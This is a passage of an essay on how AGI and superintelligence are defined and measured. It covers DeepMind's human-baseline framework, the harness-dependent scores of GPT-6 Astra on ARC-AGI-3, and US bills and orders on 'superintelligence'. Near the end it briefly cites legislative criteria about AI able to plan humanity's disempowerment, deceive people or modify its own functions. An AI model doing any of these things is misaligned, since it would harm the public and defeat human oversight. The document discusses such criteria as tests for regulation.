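Comparing the machine with the best expert is also complicated, because the best planner and the best communicator are probably different people. A machine that beats both has beaten a team, and beating an organisation would be a higher threshold still.

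### Google DeepMind's human baselines

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, make most of these choices openly. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
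- executive functions, which include planning

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Unlike the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted, this one includes social ability as a separate faculty. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed alongside the faculties.

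Under this proposal, testers use private questions, so that no system can have seen the answers, and an independent party checks the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools as the machine. The machine's score on each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

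Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything. They would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about such a system, because no practical sample covers everything people can do.

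If scores on ten faculties followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all of them. The other ten would fall below the median on at least one faculty, which is the profile said to show significant weaknesses. A machine with that profile may therefore be no more limited than most people, unless it is far below the median on something. A report that a machine "falls below the human median" needs to give the size of the shortfall.

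Under the same assumptions, only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A machine that did so would be extraordinarily versatile, but one person in a hundred would still outperform it on any given faculty. The machine would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since he requires a machine to greatly exceed human performance.

A stricter test would require the machine to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. A tester could also raise the bar just by recruiting more people, since on a bell curve the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Once a machine beats everybody, its percentile can't rise further, so this scale, like Hendrycks and colleagues' capped scores,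 can't show that a machine exceeds us by a wide margin.

The framework calls for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers don't always disclose how their systems work inside, and a test of the bare model may not show what the product can do. Burnell and colleagues admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that connects it to a task and manages its inputs and memory. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory.

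Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't settle which tools to allow. A code interpreter, for example, is of little use to an adult who can't program. Some faculties also lack good tests, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The framework therefore describes how to check a claim that AGI has arrived, but no one can use it to do so yet.

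### Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, presents a framework for evaluating definitions rather than machines. The framework grades each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. It then audits who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it.

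The paper tests the framework on the deliberately strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 and sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement.

| Kind of definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can be certified |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
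| Position on a ladder of capability levels | Not certified |
| Profile of mental abilities (psychometric) | Not certified |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not certified |
| Refusal to define AGI | No yes-or-no answer |

The psychometric result is the most useful because the claim is worded in that approach's terms. The claim keeps Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult as the benchmark but replaces that adult's whole range of abilities with "many cognitive tasks". A reader who recognises the benchmark could wrongly conclude that a machine had matched the whole range.

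The author chose, graded and applied the definitions alone, and says that other people still need to try the framework. The verdict on learning new skills also rests on old evidence from a 2025 competition run by ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of how well AI systems learn. The best entry solved only 24% of a private set of puzzles. By September 2026, a model had scored nearly 100% on a newer ARC Prize test, and people disagreed about what that meant.

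### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a player into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features its developer designed for it. These features let Astra keep its private reasoning from one request to the next and summarise sessions that outgrew its memory. The difference in scores was largest when Astra used low reasoning effort, scoring 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness.

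OpenAI had already described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard test discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once a session grew too long. When OpenAI's researchers changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

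Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but readers of the original reports could credit the new model with the whole gain when part of it came from the harness.

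The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all work under the same restrictions. The higher score seems more relevant for predicting what a product can do in the world, since customers won't switch off its memory. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

The human baseline is just as easy to misread. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that an average person solves them all. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it, so the baseline leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. Astra's 62.7% is therefore well below human level if that means 100%, but above it if that means the average tester's estimated score. The comparison with the average tester is only rough, because OpenAI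 made its estimate while studying the public games, whereas Astra's score comes from a partly private set.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Efficiency could be measured in actions or in money. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The run in which Astra scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

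Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life, and they don't test whether a system can persuade anyone or remember a conversation from last month. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't mean that a system can do 99.9% of what people can do, and anyone setting a threshold for AGI still has to choose which abilities count.

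OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

The two men may agree about what Astra can do. Walsh doubts that it matches *all* human cognitive abilities, while OpenAI's charter only requires a system to outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. A system could fail at something trivial and still meet the charter's definition. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on evaluating AI, objects that the charter contains a value judgement about which work is economically valuable. For instance, if caring for a relative at home doesn't count because nobody pays for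 it, a machine can meet the definition without being any good at it.

### "Superintelligence" in statements and laws

In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. The demand doesn't set a threshold for superintelligence, but the statement's preamble describes machines that would be significantly better than all humans at essentially every cognitive task.

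American bills use lower thresholds. A 2025 Senate bill, summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would set up a government programme to test advanced AI. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. Their summary of their definition, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, differs slightly from the description in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

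| Text | Abilities required | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significantly better |
| S. 2938, in Legisletter's summary | Most domains, plus long periods of autonomy and perhaps self-modification | Humans | Equal is enough |
| Ban, in its sponsors' summary | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Humans | Equal is enough |
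| Ban, in Roll Call's description | "Across domains" | Humans | Better |

The ban on superintelligence proposed in Congress would, as its sponsors have worded it, outlaw even a machine that only matched people across a broad range of tasks. Most writers would call such a machine an AGI, but someone who hears that Congress might ban superintelligence could picture a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

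None of the four texts makes clear which humans it refers to. Even "all humans" could mean each person separately or humanity working together.

The sponsors' summary partly answers the question about tools, because their ban covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold, and changing the harness is an easy modification. If ARC-AGI-3 were part of the legal test, Astra's 99.9% would therefore be a better guide than its 62.7%.

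Sanders and Casar also propose a criterion that does not compare AI systems with people. Their ban would cover any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the American government. This criterion addresses the danger directly, but it is hard to test safely. A court would also have to decide whether the ban applies to a superb planner that has no network connection but could carry out its plans if someone gave it access.

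Both bills also use amounts of computation, which are much easier to check. Quiver Quantitative reports that S. 2938 treats an AI system as advanced if it requires more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders-Casar bill would pause systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, when the system has no abilities to test. But it measures the computation put into a system rather than the resulting ability. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in less than three and a half years.

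On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and it includes no comparison with human abilities. A program that recommends films would therefore count, and people who read that an agency had started using super intelligence could wrongly conclude that it had a machine more intelligent than its staff.

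On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits in it. Neither that account nor the long quotations in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* define super intelligence. The companies' commitments concern the advanced models they already develop, so signing doesn't show that they think any of those models surpasses people.

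The substitution test shows how much these uses conflict. A ban on "superintelligence" in the sense used in Trump's order would outlaw route planners and spam filters. In the 2025 statement's sense, the word refers to a machine that may not exist, yet the order told agencies to use it for software they already have. Trump's science adviser had until late November 2026 to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. Arnold & Porter notes that the order didn't say whether the proposal would become public.

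### When a vague term is enough

Many people would reply that a warning doesn't need an exact threshold. A "deep water" sign works without giving the depth, because nobody who can't swim should go near the edge. If every reasonable definition of superintelligence includes machines that could overpower us, people who disagree about the borderline can still agree that nobody should build such a machine yet. They can also agree to pay for research, or to require companies to report what they are building.

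Precise thresholds also have drawbacks. If a machine had to match people on all ten faculties to meet the threshold, a developer could leave it unable to store memories, sell the memory separately, and stay within the law. A definition written today might also leave out an ability that turns out to be the dangerous one. A legislature could reasonably create an agency first and let its experts work out the threshold, as long as the agency has to publish one before it punishes anybody.

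This defence is convincing as long as nobody has to apply the word to a particular machine, but it fails when a mistake could send somebody to prison. Sanders and Casar propose sentences of up to 20 years, and an engineer can't tell from the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" whether next month's model is legal. GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult on only two of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which doesn't sound broad. But a prosecutor could divide mathematics and writing into dozens of tasks and say that GPT-5 matched people on most of them.

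A vague term is also inadequate when the people who apply it have something to gain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that whoever defines AGI decides when a company can announce its arrival, which can affect share prices, regulation and contracts. A company could use a low threshold to impress investors and a high one with regulators. To prevent this, an outside body could set the threshold before the test and require the company to use it with both.

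Lawmakers could use a low threshold, such as an amount of computation, to decide which systems to inspect, and a much more demanding one to decide which to ban. Roll Call reports that Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Inspectors could test for these without deciding whether a machine is a superintelligence, but they would need a threshold for deception too, since a chatbot that bluffs at poker can deceive people.
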